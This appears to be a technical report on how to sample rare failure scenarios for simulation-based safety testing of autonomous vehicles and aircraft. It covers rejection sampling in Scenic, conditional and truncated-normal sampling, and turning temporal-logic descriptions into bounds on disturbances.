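If compiled code draws and tests a trajectory in one microsecond, a million draws take one second, much less than the truck planner's 47 seconds per run. Rejection takes longer than the run only when P(φ) falls below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With monitoring software that needs 6 milliseconds per trajectory, a million draws take 100 minutes, far longer than the run, so a faster test would help more than a faster simulator.

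If 16.4% of the kept trajectories fail, as in the earlier left-turn case, finding each failure takes about six simulations. These failures are exact draws from the failure distribution restricted to φ, because discarding the safe runs is another round of rejection sampling.

Applying rejection sampling directly to the failure set E is the same as plain Monte Carlo simulation, because each test requires a complete run. The limit on approximation also applies to E, so the distance between the output distribution and the failure distribution is at least (1 − P(E))ⁿ for any method of choosing among n nominal runs.

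When the simulator is fast, like the one for the left turn, drawing samples and testing them against the description can take most of the time, even if the description is simple. The same is true when a tester compares many descriptions, as in Corso and Kochenderfer's genetic search, which needs conditional draws for each candidate description.

### Rejection in the scenario language Scenic

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language of the same name for describing probability distributions over test scenes. A Scenic program might put one car at a uniformly random point on the road and another between 20 and 40 m ahead of it. Each run makes these random choices and outputs one *scene*, which specifies every object's position, heading and other properties.

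A program can also state requirements, which play the role of φ. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, Scenic discards every run in which x is 0.5 or less, which leaves x uniform between 0.5 and 1. Requirements therefore condition the distribution that the program defines. By default, Scenic also requires that objects lie inside the workspace, do not overlap, and are visible from the reference car, so even a program with no explicit requirements may need several attempts to produce a scene.

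Scenic also offers soft requirements, which a program enforces only with a stated probability. Fremont and colleagues write that a requirement enforced with probability 0.9 will hold in at least 90% of scenes. This is true if the sampler randomly chooses whether to enforce the requirement once per scene, before it starts rejecting. If it chooses again at every attempt, unenforced attempts are accepted far more often and make up most of the output when the requirement is rarely met. A requirement that holds in 0.1% of unrestricted scenes would then hold in only about 1% of the accepted ones. The language's formal definition corresponds to a new choice at every attempt, because under it every violating run is discarded and the probabilities of the rest are rescaled.

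The first version of Scenic described only static scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviour over time, along with requirements that must hold at every step of a simulation ("always") or at some step ("eventually"). Violating an "always" requirement ends the run immediately, while an "eventually" requirement may not be settled until the run is over. These requirements can concern states that the simulator produces, and Scenic has no model of the physics, so testing them takes simulation time, unlike testing a requirement on the initial scene.

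Fremont and colleagues used the extended language to test a driving program as it turned right at an intersection while a crossing car ran a red light. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and the cars came within 5 m of each other, which counted as a violation, in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. Failures were easy to find because the crossing car ran the light in every simulation. The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary traffic, both for that reason and because the crossing car's speed was drawn uniformly between 5 and 12 m/s rather than from real traffic data.

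### Pruning impossible regions

Before rejection sampling, Scenic removes parts of the sample space that cannot contain a valid scene. If the remaining region S contains all of φ, the sampler can draw from p restricted to S and reject as before. The result is still exact, and the mean number of draws falls from 1/P(φ) to P(S)/P(φ).

The simplest rule applies to objects that must fit inside a region. Suppose a car 2 m wide must fit entirely on a road 7 m wide, and the program draws the car's centre uniformly from the road. A centre less than 1 m from either edge always leaves part of the car off the road, so Scenic can restrict the centre to the middle 5 m. This removes two-sevenths of the draws, all of which would have been rejected.

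Another rule uses headings, which Scenic gets by representing roads as polygons, each with a traffic direction. If the program asks for an oncoming car at most 50 m away, the reference car can only be in places with an opposing lane within 50 m, so Scenic removes the rest of the map. When a scene needs several lanes of traffic side by side, a related rule removes roads too narrow for all of them, except the parts close enough to another road that can hold some of the cars.

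The 2020 version added a rule based on reachability. If a car must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 12 m/s, it has to start within 120 m of the intersection. Pruning the more distant starting points avoids simulations that could never meet the requirement. This saves more time per discarded draw than the geometric rules do, because those only avoid quick tests on static scenes.

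Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario in their experiments took at most several hundred attempts and produced a scene within a few seconds. That is far fewer than the million draws for two speedups. An average of several hundred attempts corresponds to an acceptance probability of a few in a thousand, so the requirements were not very restrictive. Pruning reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more in some cases, but a factor of 3 would still leave about 330,000 draws for a condition with probability 10⁻⁶.

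### Three-dimensional scenes and more vehicles

Later work made each test faster. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) extended the language to three dimensions and replaced bounding boxes with precise shapes. Checking whether two detailed shapes overlap is slow, so Scenic 3.0 first applies quick tests that settle the simple cases. These tests make sampling between 10 and 1,000 times faster, but they do not change the acceptance probability, so the number of draws stays the same.

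The precise shapes also corrected the collision check. Earlier versions treated a chair tucked under a table as a collision because the boxes around them overlap, and rejected every such scene. A program that required one would have run forever. Vin and colleagues also allowed requirements in linear temporal logic, which resembles STL but orders events by time step instead of using intervals in seconds. In one of their examples, a crossing car must stay hidden from the test car until the two are less than 75 m apart.

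Even with pruning and faster tests, the acceptance probability falls rapidly as constraints accumulate. If each constrained coordinate has a 10% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, three objects in a plane all pass with probability 10⁻⁶, and three objects in space with probability 10⁻⁹. Babikian and colleagues compared their own method with three variants of Scenic on three realistic road maps and concluded that Scenic's sampling does not scale well enough for safety testing. Their method measures numerically how badly a scene violates each required relation between vehicles, then searches for a scene with no violations. This can find valid scenes that rejection sampling would take too long to reach, but the search is not designed to produce them in the proportions of p(x | x ∈ φ). Testers can therefore use the scenes as starting points, but should not estimate a failure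 rate from them.

*ProbRobScene* (2020), a scene language for robots that handle objects, still samples from a distribution but avoids most of the rejection. According to the paper, simple rejection often works in two dimensions, but in three dimensions a few geometric constraints can leave only a tiny fraction of the volume. ProbRobScene therefore first computes the region that the combined constraints allow, then samples points directly from the resulting convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents.

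## Exact sampling inside a known region

If a description φ restricts the disturbances in a simple enough way, a sampler can draw exactly from p(x | x ∈ φ) and generate only trajectories that satisfy φ. In the left-turn example, φ requires major speedups in the first two steps. The steps are independent, so the sampler sets those two to "major speedup" and draws the other nine from their nominal probabilities. Rejection sampling needs a million draws per trajectory to sample the same distribution. If φ allowed a speedup of either size, the sampler would choose between them at their nominal odds, ten medium speedups to one major.

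### One variable in an interval

For a continuous variable, the sampler uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability that the variable is at most x. To draw a value between a and b, it draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

x = F⁻¹( F(a) + U · (F(b) − F(a)) )

The inverse function F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value. The number in the outer brackets is uniform between F(a) and F(b), so the result is at most x with probability (F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)). That is the variable's distribution function given that it lies between a and b, so the draw is exact.

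Suppose a tester of the runway approach wants a gust of at least 0.09, which is three standard deviations. Such a gust has probability 0.00135, so rejection sampling needs about 740 draws on average, while the formula needs only one. For U = 0.5, the formula gives a gust of 0.096, so half of all gusts above 0.09 are below 0.096. If the disturbances are independent and each has its own interval, the sampler applies the formula to each disturbance separately.

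Rounding can make the formula inaccurate far out in the tail. Giesy, Crespo and Kenny (2008), in *Approximation of Failure Probability Using Conditional Sampling*, give the example of a standard normal variable exceeding 8.25. The probability of this is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, but standard floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so computing the tail as 1 − F(8.25) gives a result 40% too high. The normal distribution is symmetric, so F(−8.25) equals the same probability, and software computes it to at least 12 digits.

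### A safe sphere around the normal case

That paper, from NASA's Langley Research Center, mainly addresses a harder problem, in which the tester does not know the failure set E but does know a region that contains none of it. Giesy and colleagues describe a system by a list of uncertain parameters, which correspond to x here, and a list of requirements. Each requirement is a function of the parameters that is positive when the system violates that requirement.

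Their method starts with a small sphere or box around the nominal parameter values and expands it until it touches the failure set. In practice, an optimiser searches for the closest failing point for each requirement, and the nearest of these points sets the size of the sphere. For a box, distance means the largest deviation of any one parameter, measured relative to the length of the box in that direction. All failures then lie outside the region, so

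P(E) = P(outside) · P(E | outside)

The first factor has a formula for simple shapes. (Giesy and colleagues write this factor as ψ, which this report uses above for a specification.) Only the second factor requires the simulator.

They propose two ways to estimate it. Their *rejection method* draws from the nominal distribution but simulates only the points outside the safe region, because the outcome inside is already known. This reduces the number of simulations but not the number of draws. With n simulated points, it is about as accurate as plain simulation with n/P(outside) runs. In one example with two normal variables and a safe circle of radius 3.25, P(outside) is about 0.005, and the method reduced the number of simulations by about two orders of magnitude. The optimiser needed 15 evaluations on average to find the circle.

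Their *conditional sampling* method draws only points outside the region, so it saves draws as well. For a sphere, the variables must be independent standard normals, possibly after a change of variables. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, so direction and distance are independent. To draw a point outside a sphere of radius R, the sampler:

1. draws one standard normal number per variable and divides the resulting vector by its length, which gives a uniformly random direction;
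2. draws a distance r greater than R with the inverse formula, using the distribution function of the distance;
3. multiplies the direction by r.

With four variables, the distance exceeds r with probability (1 + r²/2) · e^(−r²/2), so the second step only requires solving one equation for r.

For a box, the variables must be independent but don't have to be normal. The sampler draws them one at a time, and once one lands outside its interval, it draws the rest from their nominal distributions. Until then, each draw has to account for the chance that a later variable will land outside. If two variables each have a 1% chance of being outside, the probability that at least one is outside is 0.0199, so the sampler puts the first one outside with probability 0.01/0.0199, or 50.3%. If the first is inside, the second must be outside.

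### One failure in 293 draws

Giesy and colleagues tested the sphere on a problem with four standard normal variables and a known answer. The system fails when 10u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ exceeds a limit chosen to make P(E) equal 10⁻⁹. The nearest failure is 5.9978 from the centre. The formula above gives a probability of 293 × 10⁻⁹ for points beyond that distance, so about one conditional draw in 293 is a failure.

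They made 100 separate estimates with 100,000 draws each. Of these, 92 were within 10% of the true value, and the worst was off by about 14%. This is close to what theory predicts, since each estimate is based on about 341 failures and so has a standard error of 5.4%. Pooling all 10 million draws gave 0.9926 × 10⁻⁹, an error of 0.74%. The experiment took six minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Plain simulation, or their own rejection method, would need about 34.13 trillion draws for the same precision, which they estimated would take 39 years on that computer.

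They incorrectly state that plain sampling would need 1,442,695,000 draws for a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure. That number is 10⁹ divided by ln 2, but the correct figure is 10⁹ multiplied by ln 2, the 693 million calculated earlier. After 1.44 billion draws, the chance is 76%. The error does not affect the results of the test.

The estimate is correct only if the safe region contains no failures. This is certain in the test because the failure set lies beyond a flat boundary whose nearest point is easy to calculate. For a complicated simulator, an optimiser may return a failing point that is not the closest one. Suppose the sphere in the test also contained a small pocket of failures with probability 10⁻⁷. The method would still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, a hundred times too low, and more draws would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. By the 3/n rule,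 checking for such a pocket with ordinary simulation would take about 30 million runs without a failure. The tester therefore needs some other reason to trust the region, such as a proof that the optimiser finds the closest failure.

A sphere also helps less as the number of variables grows. A vector of s standard normals has a typical length of about √s, so with 40 variables most nominal draws are more than 6 from the centre. If the failure set again lies beyond a flat boundary and has probability 10⁻⁹, about 65% of ordinary draws fall outside the safe sphere, so the method reduces the number of draws needed by only about 35%. The runway problem has 11 variables (the starting offset and ten gusts), and its nearest failures are 7.25 standard deviations from the centre. Sampling outside a sphere of that radius would produce one failure in about 520,000 draws, compared with one in 2.5 trillion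 for ordinary sampling. That is still wasteful when the failure set is known completely. Hong, Song and colleagues extend the idea in *A stratified beta-sphere sampling method combined with important sampling and active learning* by dividing the space with several spheres. Their method is intended for problems with many variables and several separate failure regions.

### Failed landings without a wasted draw

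The aircraft in the runway problem fails if the sum of its starting offset and ten gusts is above 1 or below −1. A sampler can therefore choose a failing total first and then find disturbances that add up to it:

1. Draw a landing offset L from its nominal distribution, which has standard deviation 0.138, but restricted to values beyond 1. The inverse formula does this, and a coin flip decides the side.
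2. Draw a starting offset and ten gusts from the nominal distribution. Call their sum S. This will almost always be a safe landing.
3. Add 0.526 · (L − S) to the starting offset and 0.047 · (L − S) to each gust.

Each factor in the third step is a variable's share of the total variance of 0.019, to which the starting offset contributes 0.01 and each gust 0.0009. The shares add up to 1, so the corrected disturbances add up to L. Because the variables are normal, subtracting each disturbance's share of S leaves remainders that are independent of S, so the sampler can combine them with any other total. Every draw is a failed landing, and the draws follow the exact distribution of disturbances given failure, even though the failure probability is 4 × 10⁻¹³.

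*Efficient sampling from a multivariate normal distribution* (Adams, Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) gives the same correction in matrix form. This form makes correlated normal variables satisfy any number of linear equations at once, such as the earlier requirement that the third gust be exactly 0.05.

### Driving data with a fixed change of speed

Real traffic rarely follows a normal distribution. In *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios*, De Gelder, Cator and colleagues (2021) instead sample from a *kernel density estimate*, which is the average of small normal distributions, one centered on each recorded data point. To draw a sample, they pick a data point at random and add normal noise.

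Their data come from cameras over US motorways and cover 18,182 interactions between a car and the vehicle ahead. They cut the leading vehicle's speed record into 99,840 five-second pieces. A tester might want only pieces in which the leading vehicle slows by exactly 5 m/s. Adding noise to a random data point will never produce exactly that change, but each bump is still normal when conditioned on it, so the sampler can draw from the conditioned bumps directly.

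For example, in the first of two invented data points, the vehicle slows from 20 to 15.5 m/s, a drop of 4.5. In the second, it slows from 30 to 28 m/s, a drop of 2. The noise in each speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the drop has a variance of 2.

The sampler weights each data point by the density of its bump at the required drop of 5 m/s. The weights are e^(−0.5²/4) = 0.94 for the first point and e^(−3²/4) = 0.11 for the second, so it picks the first about nine times as often as the second. The constraint fixes the difference between the two speeds but leaves their average free. If the sampler picks the first point, it draws the average from a normal distribution with mean 17.75 m/s and standard deviation 0.71 m/s. With an average of 17.75 m/s, the vehicle slows from 20.25 to 15.25 m/s.

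The general algorithm does the same for any set of linear equations. It rotates the coordinates to separate the directions that the constraint fixes from the free ones, weights the data points by their distance from the constraint in the fixed directions, and draws values for the free directions from a normal distribution. If the noise is correlated between fixed and free directions, the algorithm also shifts the centre of each bump. It computes the weights once per constraint, in time proportional to the number of data points. De Gelder and colleagues drew a million samples with a 5 m/s drop, and the histogram matched the density calculated directly from the estimate.

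They also applied it to full speed profiles of 51 values, one every 0.1 seconds. A density estimate in 51 dimensions would need far too much data, so they first compressed each profile to four numbers. Because the compression is linear, a condition on the speeds is also a linear condition on those four numbers. They could then generate, for example, 50 different profiles that all start at 15 m/s and end at 10 m/s.

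The method requires normal bumps and does not extend to inequalities such as "slows by at least 5 m/s". For inequalities that are not too severe, de Gelder and colleagues suggest ordinary rejection sampling. The draws are exact only for the estimated density, which may differ from real traffic. In a later paper, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022), de Gelder, Hof and colleagues point out that keeping too few numbers per scenario oversimplifies it, while keeping too many makes the density estimate unreliable. They choose how many to keep by comparing generated and recorded scenarios with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match the other. Comparing speeds and gaps separately could miss errors in the correlation between them.

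### Correlated variables in a box

Inequalities are harder to handle when the variables are correlated. Suppose two successive gusts, measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8, and the tester wants both to be above 2. An obvious approach is to draw the first gust from a normal distribution restricted to values above 2, then draw the second from its distribution given the first, with the same restriction. Both draws use the inverse formula, and every pair satisfies the condition.

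However, the step-by-step sampler produces pairs in the wrong proportions. The second gust exceeds 2 with probability 0.25 if the first gust is 2, and with probability 0.75 if the first is 3. The ratio of first gusts of 3 to first gusts of 2 should therefore be three times as high among pairs that meet the condition as among single gusts above 2. The sampler does not make this adjustment because it chooses the first gust without regard to the second.

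With two gusts, the sampler could correct the first draw by weighting each value by the probability that the second gust puts the pair inside the region. With d gusts, that weight is an integral over the other d − 1 gusts. *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation* (2024) notes that such integrals have no closed form unless the variables are independent.

Rejection sampling can correct the proportions. The step-by-step sampler proposes pairs, and a second stage keeps each pair with the probability that an unconstrained second gust would exceed 2. It keeps a quarter of the pairs that start with 2 and three-quarters of those that start with 3. On average it keeps about 43% of pairs, compared with 1% for rejection from the nominal distribution. But with many variables, this acceptance probability can also become tiny.

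Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, improves the proposal by shifting the mean of each variable before restricting it to its interval. If the first gust comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 instead of 0, still restricted to values above 2, the proposal produces large first gusts more often, as it should, and the acceptance probability rises from 43% to about 91%.

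The shifts have to make the proposal resemble the target as closely as possible everywhere in the box. M, the mean number of draws per accepted sample, must be at least the largest ratio of target to proposal, so Botev's *minimax tilting* chooses the shifts that minimize that largest ratio. He proves that the logarithm of the ratio is concave in the point and convex in the shifts, so there is only one solution and a standard solver can find it. The proof matters for exactness as well as speed, because if a search stopped at a local maximum, M would be too small and the samples would have the wrong distribution.

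Botev's tests include the following cases, where the acceptance probabilities for random correlations are medians over 100 correlation matrices.

| Condition | Variables | Probability of the region | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0.5 and 1 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 0.95 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.43 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 250 | 10⁻¹⁵² | 0.12 |
| Each above −0.5, random correlations | 100 | varies | 0.055 |
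| Each above 1, random correlations | 100 | varies | 0.18 |
| Regression on 601 yes-or-no survey answers | 608 | about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | 1/217 |

The rarity of the region hardly affects acceptance here, while the number of variables and how they are correlated matter much more. The first and third rows have regions of similar probability, but acceptance is eight times as high in the first. With random correlations, acceptance can even be higher in a more remote region. In the regression example, the step-by-step proposal without shifts would have an acceptance probability of around 10⁻¹⁶.

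Botev considers the method generally reliable up to about 100 variables. In a simulation with one disturbance every 0.18 seconds, 100 variables cover 18 seconds of driving. *Scalable Sampling of Truncated Multivariate Normals Using Sequential Nearest-Neighbor Approximation* (2024) reports that the acceptance rate becomes too low to be practical above about 1,000 variables. It proposes a series of smaller restricted draws, which keeps the acceptance probability constant but only approximates the target distribution.

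Another option is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each sample by modifying the previous one. Zhang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *hdtg*, tested two such samplers with 100 to 1,600 variables. Both reached an effective sample size of 100 within an hour in every test, while minimax tilting had difficulty in several of the larger ones. Adams and colleagues also use a Markov chain to sample under inequality constraints. In their example with four variables and five inequalities, ordinary rejection kept about 0.005% of draws, whereas the chain never rejects one. They find a valid starting point by linear programming, which also shows whether the constraints contradict each other.

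Successive samples from these chains are correlated, and the early ones depend on the starting point. Their distribution is exact only in the limit of a long run. The samples are therefore not equivalent to Botev's, even though the chains are often called "rejection-free".

### Signals with timing constraints

Some descriptions restrict when events happen. In *Generation of Signals under Temporal Constraints for CPS Testing*, Barbot, Basset and Dang generate simulator input signals that satisfy such constraints. They write the constraints as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that limit how long the system may wait before each transition. For a fixed sequence of transitions, the allowed waiting times form a region with flat sides, and Barbot and colleagues sample uniformly from it.

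In their running example, two waiting times t₁ and t₂ must be positive and add up to less than 6, so the allowed region is a triangle with area 18. A common method draws t₁ uniformly between 0 and 6, and then t₂ uniformly between 0 and 6 − t₁. This gives the strip where t₁ is below 1 and the corner where t₁ is above 5 the same probability, one in six, although the strip has 11 times the area.

Uniform sampling requires t₁ to have density (6 − t₁)/18, which is proportional to the range left for t₂. (The paper prints 1 − t₁ here, which would be negative for most of the range.) The second waiting time is then uniform between 0 and 6 − t₁, so the joint density is 1/18 everywhere. The inverse formula gives t₁ = 6 · (1 − √(1 − U)), with a median of 1.76 instead of 3. For longer sequences, the range left for the remaining waiting times becomes a multidimensional volume, but Barbot and colleagues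 can still compute the distributions exactly, as ratios of polynomials, in time polynomial in the sequence length.

The inverse formula turns each point of a unit square or cube into one signal, so the inputs don't have to be random. Barbot and colleagues also use low-discrepancy sequences, which spread points more evenly than random draws. To compare the methods, they mapped 450 samples back to the unit square. They then compared the share of points in each rectangle with a corner at the origin to that rectangle's area, and took the largest difference. This difference was at most 0.020 for the low-discrepancy sequence and 0.047 for random uniform sampling, but at least 0.25 for the common step-by-step method, even with evenly spread inputs.

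In a test of an analogue-to-digital converter with 100 signals per method, the low-discrepancy signals revealed a fault at one time scale where the random ones did not. This single comparison is weak evidence that one method finds more faults. Another test simulated a battery powering a controller that switches between idle and active within set time limits. The battery lasted at least 271 time units in all 10,000 simulations and reached 272 in about 95% of them.

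That 95% is the share, by volume, of allowed switching patterns that the battery survives. It equals the probability of survival in operation only if the controller is equally likely to follow any allowed pattern. If some patterns are more likely than others, the sampler has to weight the waiting times by their nominal density, and the volumes become integrals of that density, which may no longer have a simple formula.

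## Turning a temporal-logic description into constraints

The exact samplers for boxes need a list of bounds on the disturbances, which an STL description does not directly provide. A trajectory can satisfy a formula containing "or" or "eventually" in several ways, each bounding the disturbances at different time steps. Corso and Kochenderfer use a short recursive algorithm to pick one of these ways at random and convert it into bounds. They needed it because their method for finding failures has to sample from thousands of computer-generated descriptions.

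### Searching for a description

The goal is an STL formula over the disturbances that an engineer can read and whose trajectories usually make the system under test fail and are likely under the nominal distribution p. The last two aims often conflict. In an 11-step left turn, a major speedup at every step may well cause a collision, but its probability is 10⁻³³. The run with no disturbances has probability 0.77 and is harmless. A useful formula describes trajectories with just enough disturbance to cause the failure.

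The search uses *genetic programming*, which improves a population of formulas over many generations. It stores each formula as a tree, with operators such as "and" or "always" at the branching points and comparisons such as x ≥ 2 at the leaves. It starts with 1,000 random formulas and runs for 30 generations, building each new generation mainly from the formulas with better scores. By default, the published code, *Interpretable Safety Validation* from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (sisl), produces 30% of new formulas by copying, 30% by swapping branches between two formulas, and 40% by randomly changing part of one.

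The code also limits trees to a depth of ten, but a tree that deep can hold more than a hundred comparisons, too many for anyone to read. The description is therefore readable only if the search finds a short formula that works.

To score a formula, the search draws trajectories that satisfy it, simulates them, and checks whether they fail and how likely they are under p. It does this up to 30,000 times. If every formula were as hard to satisfy as one requiring two major speedups, rejection sampling would need a million draws per accepted trajectory, so ten trajectories per formula would take 3 × 10¹¹ draws. At a microsecond per draw, that is about three and a half days. Requiring a third speedup in every formula would increase the time to nine and a half years. Random formulas can also contradict themselves, and rejection sampling would never finish on those.

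### Passing requirements down the tree

Evaluating a formula normally starts at the leaves. The program checks each comparison against the trajectory, combines the results with the operators above, and ends with one true or false answer at the top. The sampling algorithm goes in the opposite direction, because it knows the answer it wants and has no trajectory yet:

1. Require the whole formula to be TRUE.
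2. At each operator, list the requirements on its parts that would guarantee the required result. If there are several options, pick one at random.
3. Do the same for every part that must be TRUE or FALSE. Skip any part marked ARBITRARY, since its value makes no difference.
4. At each comparison, record a bound. If x ≥ 2 must be TRUE, the lower bound is 2. If it must be FALSE, x has to be below 2.

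The options depend on the operator:

| Operator | To make it TRUE | To make it FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A FALSE | A TRUE |
| A and B | A TRUE, B TRUE | A FALSE, B ARBITRARY; or A ARBITRARY, B FALSE |
| A or B | A TRUE, B ARBITRARY; or A ARBITRARY, B TRUE | A FALSE, B FALSE |
| always A | A TRUE at every step in the interval | A FALSE at one step, ARBITRARY at the others |
| eventually A | A TRUE at one step, ARBITRARY at the others | A FALSE at every step in the interval |

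"Always" is an "and" over all the steps in its interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over them, so their rows follow the same pattern as the rows for "and" and "or". With these operators, a requirement of FALSE can only arise below a "not".

The table lists only the least restrictive options. "A or B" is also true when both parts are true, but that case needs no separate option. If the algorithm requires only A, B may still turn out to be true when the sampler draws the remaining disturbances. Requiring both would add unnecessary bounds and make the trajectory less likely.

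Every trajectory that meets the recorded bounds satisfies the formula, because each row of the table guarantees the result above it. The algorithm can also produce any satisfying trajectory that p can produce. If a trajectory makes "A or B" true, it makes at least one of the two parts true, and the algorithm has some chance of picking that part. The same argument works at every operator. Importance weights can therefore correct the sampler's output, provided that one can calculate the probability of the sampler producing each trajectory.

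### A formula worked by hand

As in the earlier examples, let x be the extra acceleration of the oncoming car in the left turn. Consider this formula:

□[0 s, 0.18 s] (x ≥ 1) ∧ ( ◇[0.36 s, 0.90 s] (x ≤ −1) ∨ □[0.36 s, 0.54 s] (x ≥ 2) )

The symbols ∧ and ∨ stand for "and" and "or". In words, the oncoming car speeds up in the first two steps, then either slows down at some point in the next four steps or speeds up hard in the next two.

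The algorithm starts by requiring the whole formula to be TRUE. The top operator is "and", so both sides must be TRUE. The left side is an "always", which is TRUE only if x ≥ 1 at both 0 and 0.18 seconds, so the algorithm has not yet had to choose between alternatives.

On the right, "or" has two options. Suppose the algorithm picks the one in which "eventually" is TRUE and the hard speedup is ARBITRARY, so it skips the hard speedup. "Eventually" covers the steps at 0.36, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.90 seconds, and the algorithm picks one of them, say 0.72. It records x ≤ −1 at that step and nothing at the other three.

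| Time (s) | Bound | Disturbances the sampler can draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x ≥ 1 | medium speedup (91%), major speedup (9%) |
| 0.18 | x ≥ 1 | medium speedup (91%), major speedup (9%) |
| 0.36 | none | all seven, at nominal probabilities |
| 0.54 | none | all seven, at nominal probabilities |
| 0.72 | x ≤ −1 | medium slowdown (91%), major slowdown (9%) |
| 0.90 and later | none | all seven, at nominal probabilities |

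One pass through the tree and one draw per step produce a trajectory that satisfies the formula. A trajectory sampled from the nominal distribution satisfies it with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so rejection sampling would need about 190,000 draws.

If the algorithm had picked the hard speedup, the bounds would have been x ≥ 2 at 0.36 and 0.54 seconds. Since "eventually" has four possible steps, the formula has five possible sets of bounds in total. Each set is a box, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it is inside at least one of the five boxes. The draws within a box are exact, but the algorithm samples the boxes in the wrong proportions. It picks the hard speedup half the time, even though the slowdown is about 43,000 times as likely under p. A formula that uses only "and" and "always" has a single box, so the whole sampler is exact.

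### From bounds to disturbances

If the tree gives several bounds for the same disturbance at the same step, the sampler keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. How it draws a value between them depends on the type of distribution.

For a discrete disturbance, it removes the values outside the bounds and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which gives the 91% and 9% in the table above.

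A uniform disturbance stays uniform on the part of its range that the bounds allow. If a crossing car's speed is uniform between 5 and 12 m/s and the formula requires at least 10 m/s, the sampler draws uniformly between 10 and 12 m/s. For a normal disturbance, it uses the inverse CDF of the normal distribution truncated to the allowed interval.

In each of these cases the steps are independent, so the sampler can treat them one at a time. But disturbances such as wind or a pedestrian's acceleration usually change gradually, which a *Gaussian process* can represent. A Gaussian process is a distribution over whole signals in which the values at any set of times are jointly normal, and values closer together in time are typically more strongly correlated.

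A bound at one step of a Gaussian process affects the values at neighbouring steps. Suppose that values are measured in standard deviations, that adjacent values have a correlation of 0.8, and that the formula requires the first value to be at least 2. The sampler draws it with the inverse formula and gets, say, 2.3. The next value has no bound, but its distribution now has mean 0.8 × 2.3 = 1.84 and standard deviation 0.6, instead of 0 and 1. If the sampler drew the next value from its nominal distribution, the signal would usually jump back close to zero, which almost never happens under p.

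When several steps have bounds, the sampler must draw all the bounded values together from a multivariate normal distribution restricted to a box. Botev's minimax tilting method can sample from this distribution exactly. The sampler then draws the remaining values from their normal distribution given the bounded ones. If the formula fixes a value, such as x = 0.05, the sampler conditions the process on it using the standard formula for normal variables, as the methods for linear equations do.

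### Bounds that conflict

The random choices can lead to bounds that no trajectory meets, even if the formula has solutions. For example, a formula might require x ≥ 1 at every step from 0 to 0.36 seconds and x ≤ −1 at some step from 0.18 to 0.54 seconds. The random choice for "eventually" can be 0.18, 0.36 or 0.54 seconds. The formula already requires x ≥ 1 at the first two times, so only 0.54 seconds works.

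A sampler that reaches a conflict has to discard the bounds and choose again. In this example it needs three attempts on average, and each takes little computation because it requires no draws and no simulation. But a formula with ten separate conditions of this kind, each with one workable choice in three, would take about 59,000 attempts on average if the sampler started from the top each time.

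If "eventually" covered only 0.18 to 0.36 seconds, the formula would contradict itself and every attempt would fail. As with rejection sampling, a few failed attempts do not show whether the formula is contradictory or just hard to satisfy. This matters little for a genetic search, which can give the formula the worst possible score after a fixed number of attempts. The search may lose a good description, but it has thousands of others to try.

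Bounds can also be numerically consistent and still exclude every possible disturbance. In the left turn, x ≥ 2 and x < 3 leave an interval, but none of the seven disturbances has an acceleration in it. With a Gaussian process, bounds can be consistent but extremely unlikely to be met together. At a correlation of 0.8, if a value of at least 2 is followed directly by one of at most −2, the second value is at least six standard deviations below its expected value given the first. The sampler can produce such a trajectory, and the search should give it a low score because it is very unlikely under p.

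Constraint solvers handle conflicts more systematically. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024) translates an STL formula and a model of the system into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a variable can be 1 if part of the formula is true and 0 if it is false. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities. It can rule out whole groups of choices together, and if the formula has no solution, it can prove that. The paper was motivated by search-based tools, which often perform poorly on complex STL formulas even when the system is simple.

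Researchers disagree on which type of solver is best. The 2024 paper argues that mixed-integer programming is faster than *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which combines a solver for true-or-false logic with one for arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) proposes that SMT should have the advantage when the equations of motion can be represented efficiently, because it handles the logical structure directly. It also notes that solving time limits the size and complexity of formulas existing methods can handle.

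A drawback of using solvers for sampling is that they return one solution instead of a random draw. In the left turn, the logarithm of p(x) is a sum over steps, so a mixed-integer solver could find the most probable trajectory that satisfies a formula, but running it again would give the same trajectory. It would be sensible to use a solver to check that a formula has solutions and the random algorithm to draw them.

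### The left turn and the crosswalk

Corso and Kochenderfer tested the method on the left turn and on a car approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian. They compared the failure rate of trajectories drawn from the best description with that of an importance sampling baseline. The left-turn results below are for two starting conditions, LT1 and LT3.

| Scenario | Failure rate with description | Baseline failure rate | Improvement |
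|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, LT1 | 0.968 | 0.008 | 121 times |
| Left turn, LT3 | 0.164 | 0.0018 | 91 times |
| Crosswalk | 1.0 | 0.13 and 0.08 | 8 and 12 times |

They also report that the failures were more likely under p than those from the baseline.

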